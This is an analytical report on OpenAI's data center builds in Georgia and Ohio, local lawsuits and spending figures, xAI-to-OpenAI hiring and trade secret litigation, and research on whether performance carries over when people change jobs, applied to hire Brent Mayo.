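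OpenAI has offered $80 million in community benefits and says it will pay for all the power infrastructure the campus needs. It also plans to recirculate its cooling water, and expects ongoing water use to be similar to that of an office building with the same number of workers. In exchange, it gets a 50% cut in property tax for 15 years, although the development authority expects it to become the county's largest taxpayer. OpenAI promises "thousands" of construction and permanent jobs, but most will be in construction. The forecast for permanent staff is 400 at opening and 1,000 by 2032.

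These offers haven't ended the opposition. Krugman (2026), in *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center*, lists the main complaints as a lack of public input, environmental damage and electricity costs. Residents have brought at least three lawsuits:

- The suit covered by Lee (2026), in *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*, asks a court to declare the site's data center zoning invalid.
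- In another, plaintiffs want a judge to cancel the land deal because, they allege, the development authority broke open-meetings and public-records laws (Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026)).
- The third accuses OpenAI and local officials of fraud and racketeering, and seeks damages (Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* (2026)).

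The first two threaten the schedule more, because OpenAI might have to seek new approval in public if the plaintiffs won either one. Public opinion has moved against data centers. In a July poll, 24% of Americans supported building one within three miles of their home, down from 37% in January. Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) notes that the resistance comes from across the political spectrum.

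The county commissioners have been more receptive. On November 3, they postponed a vote on the site plan after Commissioner Roger Burdette asked for clearer protection from noise (Effingham Herald, 2026, *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan*). Residents had also questioned a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands. Two weeks later the commissioners approved the plan unanimously, though OpenAI needs more approvals before it can build (Statesboro Herald, 2026, *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes*). They postponed a decision on a moratorium until January, but the moratorium would apply to future data centers (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*).

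Richard Modliszewski of the company Octans GA represented OpenAI before the commissioners, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026). OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to need Mayo for the public role he had in Memphis.

People familiar with the Ohio project told Rooprai and Bautzer that local opposition was unlikely to delay it, because the state supports it and the developers have promised the community $80 million. They may well be right, but people close to a deal tend to be optimistic about it.

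OpenAI is also considering a new name for data centers. In November, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reported the idea as an attempt to win people over. The new name probably won't achieve much in Effingham County, where people object to noise, lost wetlands and secrecy.

### Reconciling the spending figures

The published totals for these projects range from $20 billion to $500 billion, partly because they measure different things and partly because some are much firmer than others.

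| Figure | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Stargate: 10 GW over four years | Announced goal, January 2025 |
| $20 billion | Investment in Georgia | OpenAI's pledge to obtain local incentives |
| Over $30 billion | Georgia at its full 3.2 GW | Katti's estimate |
| $500 billion | The whole Ohio campus | Press report, July 2026 |
| $350 billion | Financing for Ohio's chips | Reported talks |
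| $250 billion | Nvidia's guarantee as first discussed | Reported talks, since replaced |
| $105 billion | Maximum Nvidia would pay for the first 4.25 GW in Ohio | Signed contract, disclosed in a securities filing |

The two Georgia figures are compatible. The smaller is what OpenAI promised the county, and the larger is Katti's estimate if the campus reaches full size. Both almost certainly leave out the GPUs. If the Georgia campus has the same ratio of computing to total power as Ohio, it would support about 2.6 gigawatts of computing. At Epoch AI's typical costs, the buildings and non-computing equipment would cost about $36 billion, close to Katti's figure, and the computers would add about $77 billion. The full cost could exceed $110 billion.

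*OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) reports a $500 billion total for Ohio, which makes sense only if it includes the chips. Huang's revenue forecast works out to $47 billion per gigawatt, or about $376 billion for the full 8 gigawatts. Adding $112 billion for the data centers at Epoch AI's rate and about $37 billion for gas plants and transmission gives $525 billion. This sum is rough and has some overlap, but it is close to the reported total.

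None of this means that OpenAI has committed to spending $500 billion in Ohio. SB Energy pays for the buildings, and OpenAI's rent depends on how much SB Energy finishes. OpenAI wrote that the project depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI may be even less committed in Georgia. 金融界 reported that OpenAI had signed an agreement for the 3.2 gigawatts, but OpenAI wrote "we are contracting with Georgia Power", which could mean that the two were still negotiating.

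OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to publish its obligations, so the most reliable figures come from its partners. That should change when it sells shares to the public, because it will have to describe its computing commitments and their risks in a prospectus. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the sale would happen in 2027 or sooner.

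## What staff moves and lawsuits between xAI and OpenAI show

OpenAI had been hiring from Musk's AI businesses for about two years before it hired Mayo, and xAI had sued over the hiring. In June 2026, a few weeks before the Journal reported Mayo's move, a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit and refused to let the company file another version.

### The known moves

| Date | Person | Old post | New post at OpenAI | Already left? |
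|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Kyle Kosic | Co-founder and infrastructure engineer, xAI | Technical staff | Unclear |
| July 2025 | Uday Ruddarraju | Head of infrastructure engineering, xAI | Computing infrastructure | No gap reported |
| July 2025 | Mike Dalton | Infrastructure engineer, xAI | Computing infrastructure | No gap reported |
| September 2, 2025 | Jimmy Fraiture | Engineer, xAI | Engineer | On paid leave from xAI first |
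| September 16, 2025 | Mike Liberatore | Chief financial officer, xAI | Business finance officer | Yes, in July |
| July 2026 (reported) | Brent Mayo | Vice president of operations, xAI | Head of data center build and delivery | Unclear |
| September 2026 | Brian McCarthy | President of global revenue and field operations, SpaceX | Vice president of worldwide sales | Apparently not |
| Autumn 2026 | Ismael Elmas and Graham Seamans | SpaceX's AI business | Posts not confirmed | Unclear |

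Liberatore's new job was the closest to Mayo's. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires xAI’s Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk’s Firm* (2025) reported that he would oversee billions of dollars in spending on AI infrastructure. At xAI he had helped raise $10 billion and led efforts to add data centers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires ex-xAI CFO Mike Liberatore*.

People have also moved the other way. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left for Musk's car company Tesla in 2017. Kosic worked at OpenAI before he helped start xAI in 2023, and he returned to OpenAI in 2024. There is no public count of moves in either direction.

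### What a list from the news can show

The table is good evidence that OpenAI has repeatedly hired people who worked on xAI's computing infrastructure. Kosic, Ruddarraju, Dalton and Mayo helped build or run it, and Liberatore helped finance it.

The table includes only people whose moves were reported in the news or appeared in a court filing. In its lawsuit, xAI counted eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time in 2025. One of them, Xuechen Li, never started there. The table lists four people who moved that summer, so it is missing at least three of the other seven.

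The list also can't show whether OpenAI hires an unusual share of xAI's staff. Eight departures would be 4% of a company with 200 employees, but less than 1% of one with 1,000. To measure a trend, we would need to know how many people xAI employed in comparable jobs each year, how many left, and where each of them went. Reporters probably pay more attention to moves to OpenAI because of Musk's feud with the company, so an engineer who leaves xAI for a less famous company may go unreported.

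OpenAI was growing quickly and hired from many places, including Malone and Heyde from Meta and Katti from Intel. OpenAI also lost three leaders of its Stargate effort to Meta in the spring of 2026, about as many infrastructure people as it is known to have hired from xAI in the previous year.

The sales hires of autumn 2026 are weak evidence of a trend. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* that McCarthy had joined SpaceX only in August, when it bought the coding company Cursor, where he already had the same job. He had also worked under OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, at the software company AppDynamics. Rajic was recruiting from the data company Snowflake too, so McCarthy's hire probably had more to do with their earlier work together than with xAI.

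### Non-compete agreements in three states

A non-compete agreement forbids an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. The United States has no national ban on these agreements, so the rules depend on the state. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a ban in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

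California has the strictest rules. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that keep someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024, such contracts have also been unenforceable under California law wherever the employee signed them, though courts in other states may not follow it.

Texas allows non-competes that are part of an otherwise valid agreement and set reasonable limits on time, territory and the kind of work. The employer can meet the first condition by promising the employee confidential information and then providing it. If the limits are too broad, the judge must normally narrow them instead of throwing the clause out.

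In Tennessee, the rules on noncompete clauses come mainly from court decisions. The employer must have something to protect, such as confidential information or special training it gave the employee. Wanting to avoid ordinary competition is not enough. Judges weigh the employer's need for protection against the hardship to the employee and the public interest, and they can narrow a clause that is too broad.

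Which state's law applies could matter a great deal for someone like Mayo. If he had promised not to build AI data centers for a competitor for one year, California would treat that promise as void. A judge in Tennessee or Texas might well enforce at least part of it, because Mayo knew confidential details of xAI's construction plans and joined a direct rival. He worked mainly in and around Memphis, but xAI gave its principal place of business as Palo Alto, California.

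There is no public evidence that Mayo promised not to work for a competitor. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in its case against Li describes a standard confidentiality agreement that every employee must sign. The terms it quotes require employees to protect xAI's information, return documents and delete copies, but don't forbid working for a competitor. Li's agreement also required disputes to be heard in the courts of northern California. If Mayo signed the same form, xAI would probably have trouble using Tennessee law, which is friendlier to employers. But xAI may have had different terms for staff in Memphis.

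xAI can also delay a departing employee without a non-compete. Fraiture spent his last weeks there on garden leave, which means that he stayed on the payroll without working. If Mayo did the same, it could explain why the dates of his departure and his start at OpenAI are so hard to pin down.

### What a trade secret claim requires

A company that can't stop an employee from leaving may still be able to protect what the employee knows. xAI's lawsuits rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law from 2016. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) lists what a company has to establish. With the law's definition of a secret added, the requirements are:

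1. The company owns information that is valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.
2. It took reasonable steps to keep the information secret.
3. The defendant acquired the information by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent.

A trade secret claim is harder to win against the new employer than against the employee. If the information came through a new hire, the plaintiff must show that the employer knew, or had reason to know, that it was a secret and that the hire had no right to share it. The employer may also be liable for what its staff do with a secret in the course of their work, but the plaintiff needs some evidence that they used it after they joined.

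Some states let a company argue "inevitable disclosure", meaning that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they will inevitably use the company's trade secrets. As Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains, California rejects this argument because it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete. Under federal trade secret law, a judge also can't keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know.

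Theft of a trade secret is also a federal crime, with a maximum of ten years in prison for each count.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and worked on Grok. xAI sued him on August 28, 2025, for breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, fraud and violation of a California law on computer access.

xAI says it helped Li sell about $7 million of his shares that summer. On July 25, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. xAI says he renamed and compressed files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later. xAI also says Li admitted, in a handwritten document and in meetings where his lawyer was present, that he had copied the files and tried to hide it.

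If that account of the admission is accurate, xAI has a strong case against Li. But the admission doesn't establish that OpenAI asked for or received the files.

On September 2, Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other xAI competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li.

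The case also has a criminal side. Beck Reed Riden's lawyer Sarah Tishler, citing Li's court filings, writes that the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and took three phones and several computers. Li then invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Lin ruled that Li had to appear for questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. Beck Reed Riden describes an investigation but no charges.

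Li's case is separate from the one against OpenAI, so the dismissal in June did not end it. Its current state is unclear.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that the company had recruited its employees in order to get its secrets. Besides Li, it pointed to Fraiture, to an unnamed senior finance executive and to five other people who had gone to OpenAI.

xAI's claim about the finance executive is the most relevant to Mayo because it concerned data centers. Sherwood News' *Musk’s xAI sues OpenAI alleging theft of trade secrets* quotes xAI describing its "secret sauce" as the "unprecedented rapidity" with which it could deploy data centers. xAI alleged that the executive knew how it deployed them so quickly and took that knowledge to a similar job at OpenAI.

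OpenAI answered that xAI had misread its own evidence. The complaint quoted the executive as calling xAI's "data center team" the secret sauce, and members of a team can change jobs. This is a good legal point, and it also helps explain why OpenAI would want Mayo. If OpenAI agreed with the executive, it would have an obvious and lawful reason to hire from that team.

OpenAI argued that xAI had described misconduct by other people without connecting it to OpenAI. xAI had emphasized a link to a "cloud storage location" that a recruiter sent to Li. OpenAI said that the link led to ordinary hiring paperwork, and that xAI itself had said Li uploaded the code to a personal account. OpenAI also denied xAI's allegation that Li had given it an interview presentation on July 13.

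Fraiture allegedly used AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature, to copy source code to his own device. OpenAI argued that he couldn't have used the code after he started there on September 2, because xAI itself alleged that he had deleted it while still on garden leave. This argument holds for the files, but an engineer may remember parts of the code he has read.

xAI filed a more detailed complaint that October. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* reports that its list of secrets now included methods for cabling, power distribution and cooling in data centers, as well as vendor prices and supplier relationships. xAI also alleged that the finance executive had taken a confidential expansion plan to OpenAI. The law firm's summary includes one claim that is hard to accept. It has OpenAI learning during Li's "onboarding" that he still had xAI's code, although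 Li never started work there. Either xAI or the summary probably got this wrong.

Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Daily Journal's *xAI’s lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* quotes her finding that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or encouraged Li and Fraiture to copy the code.

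The restraining order against Li had made this claim harder for xAI. It kept him out of OpenAI, as xAI needed in August 2025, but it also meant he never had a chance to use the code there. Beck Reed Riden says other companies should expect this tension when they sue an employee first and the new employer later.

At the hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that they couldn't get evidence of encouragement until the court let them demand OpenAI's records. This argument has some merit, because the recruiter and the engineers communicated through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and outsiders can't see what happens to a file inside another company. But if a few departures were enough to give a company access to a rival's records, companies could use such lawsuits to inspect competitors and frighten their own staff into staying. xAI had also been free to seek evidence from Li and third parties in the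 other case since September 2025, though Li's refusal to answer some questions probably limited what it could learn.

In March, Lin refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to investigate. She held that xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI filed the last version of its complaint that month, and Lin dismissed it on June 15.

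This time xAI relied more on OpenAI's questions to Li about his past projects. Lin called such questions a routine part of hiring. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported her warning that xAI's argument could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". She also found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any trade secrets in the alleged presentation. Another attempt would be "futile", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

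At this stage, a judge assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a case. Lin decided that they would not support one against OpenAI. She did not decide whether Li or Fraiture took anything.

xAI has appealed. In its opening brief, which MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) summarized on August 24, it argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and had discounted supporting allegations from former xAI employees. Federal appeals often take a year or more. If xAI wins, the case will go back to Lin, and xAI will probably be able to demand documents from OpenAI. These could include records about its data center hires.

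Musk himself also sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a structure that lets investors profit. That suit, which concerned OpenAI's founding promises rather than staff or trade secrets, had also failed by mid-June 2026.

### Secret or skill

The law protects a company's secrets but lets people keep their skills. For a data center builder, the line between them isn't always clear.

Suppose xAI negotiated a discount on switchgear and promised the supplier to keep it confidential. The discounted price is probably a trade secret, because it is specific, competitors don't know it, and it would help OpenAI bargain with the same supplier. A builder who remembered the price would generally have no more right to use it than one who had copied a spreadsheet containing it. But prices go out of date, so a quote from 2024 would be worth little to OpenAI by now.

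Only part of a site design is secret. Detailed drawings of xAI's power and cooling systems are probably secret. The number of chillers outside the building is public because Epoch AI can count them in satellite images, and air permits list the permanent turbines. The general idea of repeating one liquid-cooled rack across a hall is also public.

Knowledge of what went wrong is harder to classify. If xAI spent months finding out that two components don't work well together, that result could be a trade secret, since it would save a competitor time. But no sensible builder who learned this at a previous job would install the same combination again. xAI's claim would be stronger if it had test data that no one else had, and weaker if any experienced engineer would have expected the problem.

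Experience in scheduling construction trades is mostly skill, so Mayo is free to use what he has learned about when to bring in electricians and pipefitters, how many crews can work in one hall, and which delays tend to cause others. But he shouldn't take a written xAI schedule with the length of each task and each contractor's rates. Press reports have also made xAI's general approach public, including having several trades work in the same area at once.

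Mayo is probably most valuable to OpenAI for his judgment on questions such as what to order early and which tests to run first, which he could share without revealing anything confidential. Supplier negotiations are riskier. OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping him out of price talks with xAI's main suppliers for a year or so, but it hasn't said whether it took any such precautions.

If Mayo did use a secret, xAI might be able to prove it more easily than it could in a dispute over AI models. Beck Reed Riden points out that even a model's developers can't fully explain how it works, which makes it very hard to trace the effect of one stolen file. Data centers leave more evidence because inspectors visit them, contractors work on several companies' sites, and satellites photograph the equipment outside. OpenAI also plans to publish its standard design, which SpaceX's engineers could compare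 with their own.

Courts sometimes treat unusual speed as evidence too. In a 2019 case between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide, a California judge relied partly on an expert who said AllRide couldn't have developed its technology independently in the time it had. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. It had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide.

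That reasoning would be weak against OpenAI. Experienced builders are expected to build faster, so a quick project wouldn't by itself suggest theft. OpenAI's new campuses in Georgia and Ohio also won't supply computing before 2028, which leaves plenty of time for its own engineers to develop a design.

### Claims about Mayo

No company is publicly known to have made a legal claim about Mayo's move. xAI sued OpenAI about ten months before news of the hire appeared, and had already lost the case by then. Neither Oladimeji nor TechRadar mentioned a dispute when describing his new job. The NAACP's lawsuit mentions him, but it is not about his change of employer. The lack of a public claim doesn't rule out a private letter from SpaceX's lawyers or a confidential settlement.

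SpaceX could still sue. Lin's ruling stops xAI from bringing the same claims against OpenAI again, but it wouldn't prevent a new case based on later events. SpaceX would need evidence that Mayo took documents or used a particular secret, not just that he has relevant knowledge and a similar job. To hold OpenAI liable, it would also need evidence connecting the company to what he did.

SpaceX may not have much reason to go to court. In 2025, Wayt's *How an Ex-Oilman Became the Face of Elon Musk’s Supercomputers* described Mayo as critical to Musk's ambitions to "crush OpenAI". But by the summer of 2026, SpaceX was replacing the leaders of its data center team and many of the methods Mayo had worked with. It would have to tell a court that those methods were valuable secrets while telling its own staff to stop using some of them. The law can protect a method that its owner has given up, but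 SpaceX would find it harder to persuade a judge that it had suffered serious harm.

The lawsuits may still affect how OpenAI uses Mayo. Li lost his job offer within weeks, before any court had decided whether he broke the law. After that, both Mayo and OpenAI had good reason to make sure Mayo arrived without any of xAI's files.

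## What research on job moves suggests about the effect of the hire

Mayo is free to use his skills at OpenAI, but they may be less effective there than they were at xAI. Researchers use the word "portability" for how much of a person's performance carries over when they change organizations. They have mostly studied jobs with good records of each person's results, such as stock analysis and heart surgery, and usually find that people perform less well after they move.

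### How much performance moves with the person

The best-known evidence comes from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll of professional investors ranked them among the top four in their industry. Stars who changed banks performed about 20% worse on average and had not recovered five years later. Yet 85% of the people in the business whom the researchers interviewed believed that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

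*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008), the academic paper on the same research, found that the size of the fall depended on the kind of move. Analysts who went to a weaker bank or moved alone declined the most. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then recovered. Analysts who joined a stronger bank, or brought colleagues with them, had no significant decline.

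This is probably because a large bank gives its analysts assistants, data and a sales team that promotes their work. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in less than an hour. But the rankings measure clients' opinions, so an analyst whose research was just as good could also drop in them because a smaller sales team reached fewer clients.

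Surgeons' performance can be measured more objectively, by whether their patients survive. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) compares the same heart surgeons' results at different hospitals at about the same time. The working-paper version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. About 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital in a typical quarter.

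After adjusting for how sick the patients were, the researchers found that a surgeon's practice at one hospital didn't help much at another. The average patient's risk of dying was 1.8%. If a surgeon had done 18 more operations at a hospital in the previous quarter, a patient's risk of dying there was 0.34 percentage points lower. Ten more operations at other hospitals lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

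The surgeons knew the staff and equipment better at the hospitals where they worked most, but they may also have had more influence there and been able to demand the best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano accounted for this influence, the difference between the two kinds of experience became much less certain. They estimated that if every surgeon who split their work between hospitals treated all their patients at their main one, this would prevent only about 12 of Pennsylvania's 598 deaths a year from this operation.

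*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, a later study, looked at 71 heart and chest surgeons over the ten years after a new procedure appeared. It found that experience with the procedure itself helped more than related experience, but its benefit depended more on the hospital. If construction is similar, Mayo's time at Colossus is his most valuable experience and the hardest to transfer, while his oil rig experience is more general.

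Executives have broader jobs, and their results are harder to separate from their companies'. Bertrand and Schoar (*Managing with Style*, 2003) tracked about 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They estimated how each company should have performed given its size, its usual results and the year, then checked whether companies did better or worse than expected under the same manager.

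For return on assets, which is profit relative to the value of what a company owns, about 31% of the difference carried over. If a manager's first company earned ten percentage points more than expected, the second earned about three points more. For capital investment, the figure was only 5%. Capital investment is how much a company spends on buildings and equipment, not how quickly it builds, so it is a loose parallel to Mayo's work.

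Mayo is also less senior than most of the people in that study. When Bertrand and Schoar measured performance by operating cash flow, which is harder to manipulate than reported profit, they detected an effect for chief executives but not for finance chiefs or other executives. We should therefore be cautious about expecting one construction manager to change a company's results, though he could speed up a particular site.

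### Why a star often does worse the next year

Companies don't hire at random. They look for people whose last project went well, and some of that success is usually luck. The next result will then tend to be closer to average even if the person is just as good. This is called regression to the mean, and a simple formula describes it:

expected next result = average + r × (last result − average)

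Here r is the share of a result's difference from the average that we should expect to carry over to the next project. Suppose fitting out a data center takes 150 days on average, and one manager's team does it in 90. If r is 0.5, we should expect the next one to take 120 days, even with the same manager, team and employer. A company that hired the manager after the 90-day project might blame the move for a 30-day slowdown that we should expect even without it.

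Regression to the mean probably explains some of the decline among star analysts, because the researchers chose them for their high rankings. It can't easily explain all of the decline, because the researchers also compared movers with stars who stayed, and luck should have faded for both groups. Analysts who joined stronger banks didn't decline significantly either, although stronger banks may pick analysts who are still improving.

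The surgeon study largely avoids the problem by comparing hospitals over the same period. In the executive study, the 31% reflects both good luck that didn't last and skill that didn't transfer, so the managers may have brought a higher share of their skill with them.

People who move also differ from people who stay. *Markets for Inventors* found that the quality of IBM inventors' work affected their chances of moving to another company. In the executive study, boards may have chosen managers who suited a change they already wanted. Bertrand and Schoar checked the three years before each manager arrived and found almost no sign that the change had already begun. That makes it more likely that the managers mattered, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the companies had hired someone else.

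It isn't clear which way selection works in Mayo's case. OpenAI may have pursued him because he was unusually good at the job, or simply because Colossus was famous. He left around the time SpaceX was replacing its data center leaders, so he may also have had reasons to go that had little to do with OpenAI's offer.

xAI's speed was probably not just luck, since the company repeated it at its second Memphis site. But it still had the same owner and much of the same team, so the second build is weak evidence about what Mayo could do elsewhere.

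### What a company can learn from someone it hires

A new employee who doesn't repeat an earlier success can still be useful by teaching colleagues something they didn't know. In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu used patents to study engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. They found that knowledge was more likely to spread when the new employer was less tied to its existing methods, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the company's main technical areas.

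OpenAI fits this description fairly well. It is a software company that had little experience leading its own construction before the Georgia project, and its infrastructure team has changed too often to have many fixed habits. But the study relies on patents, and much of what a builder knows is practical judgment that nobody would patent. The study is therefore better evidence about inventions, such as a new cooling design, than about practical skills, such as scheduling electricians.

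*When do firms learn by hiring*, a newer study by Pham and colleagues, used a computer model instead of data on real companies. It also found that organizations whose practices fit together closely have trouble absorbing new ideas because existing staff keep returning to the old approach. In complex environments, struggling companies that hired many people at once could learn less because the newcomers gave conflicting advice.

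OpenAI has hired infrastructure leaders from Google, Meta, Intel and xAI within two years, so it could have this problem. One decision for Georgia is whether to install full backup systems before opening, as large cloud companies do, or later, as xAI often did. Mayo may win such arguments more easily than most newcomers because Ruddarraju, who runs the whole organization, also came from xAI.

New hires can also cause problems for existing staff. Groysberg and colleagues reported that coworkers sometimes resented a star's pay and withheld information, and that banks' share prices fell by an average of 0.74% when they announced a star hire. IESE Business School's *Why hiring star talent may undercut other employees and the company* (2018) also warns that in many businesses, existing staff are unlikely to benefit once the company shifts resources to the newcomer. This risk is probably smaller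 with Mayo than with a celebrity hired above an established team, because he took over one part of a job that OpenAI was already dividing.

### How far a construction manager resembles an analyst or a surgeon

Groysberg and colleagues chose to study analysts partly because analysts should be among the people who can change employers most easily. Most lived in the New York area, covered the same industry after changing banks and kept the same clients. Mayo has to deal with different utilities, regulators and partners in different states. If analysts perform worse after moving despite keeping so much of their old job, a construction manager's performance could easily fall more.

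Surgeons are a closer match because they lead a team and rely on equipment that somebody else owns. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* reports that the nature of a job can determine whether a star succeeds on a new team. Running a construction site is much more like the job of a receiver in American football, who needs a quarterback who knows where he will run, than that of a punter, who mostly needs a good kick.

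Research on rehired employees supports this. *In with the old* (2021) compared 2,053 rehired employees with 10,858 new ones at a large health care organization over eight years. The rehired employees performed better at first, especially in jobs that required more internal coordination. Mayo's job involves a lot of coordination, and he had to learn how OpenAI works from scratch.

But skills are easier to move in construction than in surgery. Most of the people who build a data center work for contractors, who move from one customer's site to another, while a hospital's nurses stay when a surgeon leaves. OpenAI and its developers can hire some of the same firms that worked in Memphis. Builders are also used to assembling a new team for every project.

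Theory also suggests that the choice of manager matters for such large projects. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that small differences in managers' expertise can lead to very different decisions in complex environments, because managers concentrate on what they know best. Such a focus could help OpenAI if power and commissioning are the main difficulties, but it could also lead Mayo to favor solutions that worked in Memphis over ones that suit Georgia.

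### What Mayo could bring from xAI

The table sorts the main reasons for xAI's speed by how likely they are to help Mayo at OpenAI. These are judgments based on the research and on what is known about the two companies.

| What helped at xAI | Would it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to order early and which work to overlap | Mostly | The same steps occur at every large site |
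| Contacts at suppliers and contractors | Partly | They want OpenAI's business too, but its partners do much of the buying |
| Experience with on-site generation | Partly | The engineering is similar, but permits depend on the state |
| Musk's authority | No | Mayo needs support from OpenAI's own leaders |
| Willingness to take legal and engineering risks | Only if OpenAI shares it | Top managers and lenders decide this |
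| The team in Memphis | A small part | Some engineers came to OpenAI, but most of the team did not |

*Revisiting the Portability of Performance Paradox* (Raffiee and Byun, 2020) found that US lobbyists also did worse after changing firms, but the decline was smaller and shorter if they brought useful relationships with them. It was also smaller if their skills filled a gap at the new firm, but not if the firm already had similar skills. Mayo's background in heavy construction fills a gap at OpenAI, so his decline might be smaller than the average in these studies.

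His contacts will help less where OpenAI doesn't do the buying. At the Stargate site in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In Ohio, SB Energy runs the construction and will presumably choose most of the contractors. A supplier who would do Mayo a favor in Georgia may have no reason to do one for Oracle or SB Energy.

Mayo's biggest loss in the move is Musk's authority. Musk could approve huge spending and accept lawsuits, while OpenAI's leaders also have to satisfy lenders and landlords. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that top managers who change companies help explain how exposed those companies are to swings in the wider market. Market exposure is a different kind of risk from running turbines without a permit, but the finding fits the idea that a company's appetite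 for risk comes partly from its top managers, a group that doesn't include Mayo.

### Whether former colleagues help

The finding that analysts who moved with colleagues had no significant decline applies only partly to Mayo, who joined several people from xAI at OpenAI. The analysts brought the researchers, salespeople and traders they worked with every day. Mayo arrived about a year after Ruddarraju and the other engineers, and none of the known hires from xAI was a site manager or a buyer, the people a head of construction relies on most.

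Moving as a group doesn't guarantee success either. After the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to County NatWest, a British-owned rival. Groysberg and colleagues report that most of the stars had left within two years. Teams that a healthy company recruits may do better partly because the new employer is willing to spend more on them.

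Ruddarraju can still help a great deal. He knows how xAI worked and has had a year to learn how OpenAI works, so he can explain each company's methods to people from the other. He also has the authority to give Mayo staff and money. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts performed better when they had more high-quality colleagues, which suggests that the strength of OpenAI's existing team will also matter, wherever its members came from.

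### How much might be left

It seems plausible that Mayo personally saved xAI days or weeks. If he saved two weeks on a site with 100,000 GPUs, that time was worth about $177 million at the price Anthropic pays for Colossus. If only 31% of that effect carried over to OpenAI, as with executives' return on assets, he would save OpenAI a little over four days, worth about $55 million. This is a rough calculation, and the 31% comes from a very different job and could be far off.

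Mayo would also have to stay long enough to deliver those savings. Of the star analysts who changed banks, 36% left their new employer within three years and another 29% in the next two. At those rates, he would have about a one-in-three chance of still being at OpenAI in summer 2031, a year before the last phases in Georgia and Ohio are due.
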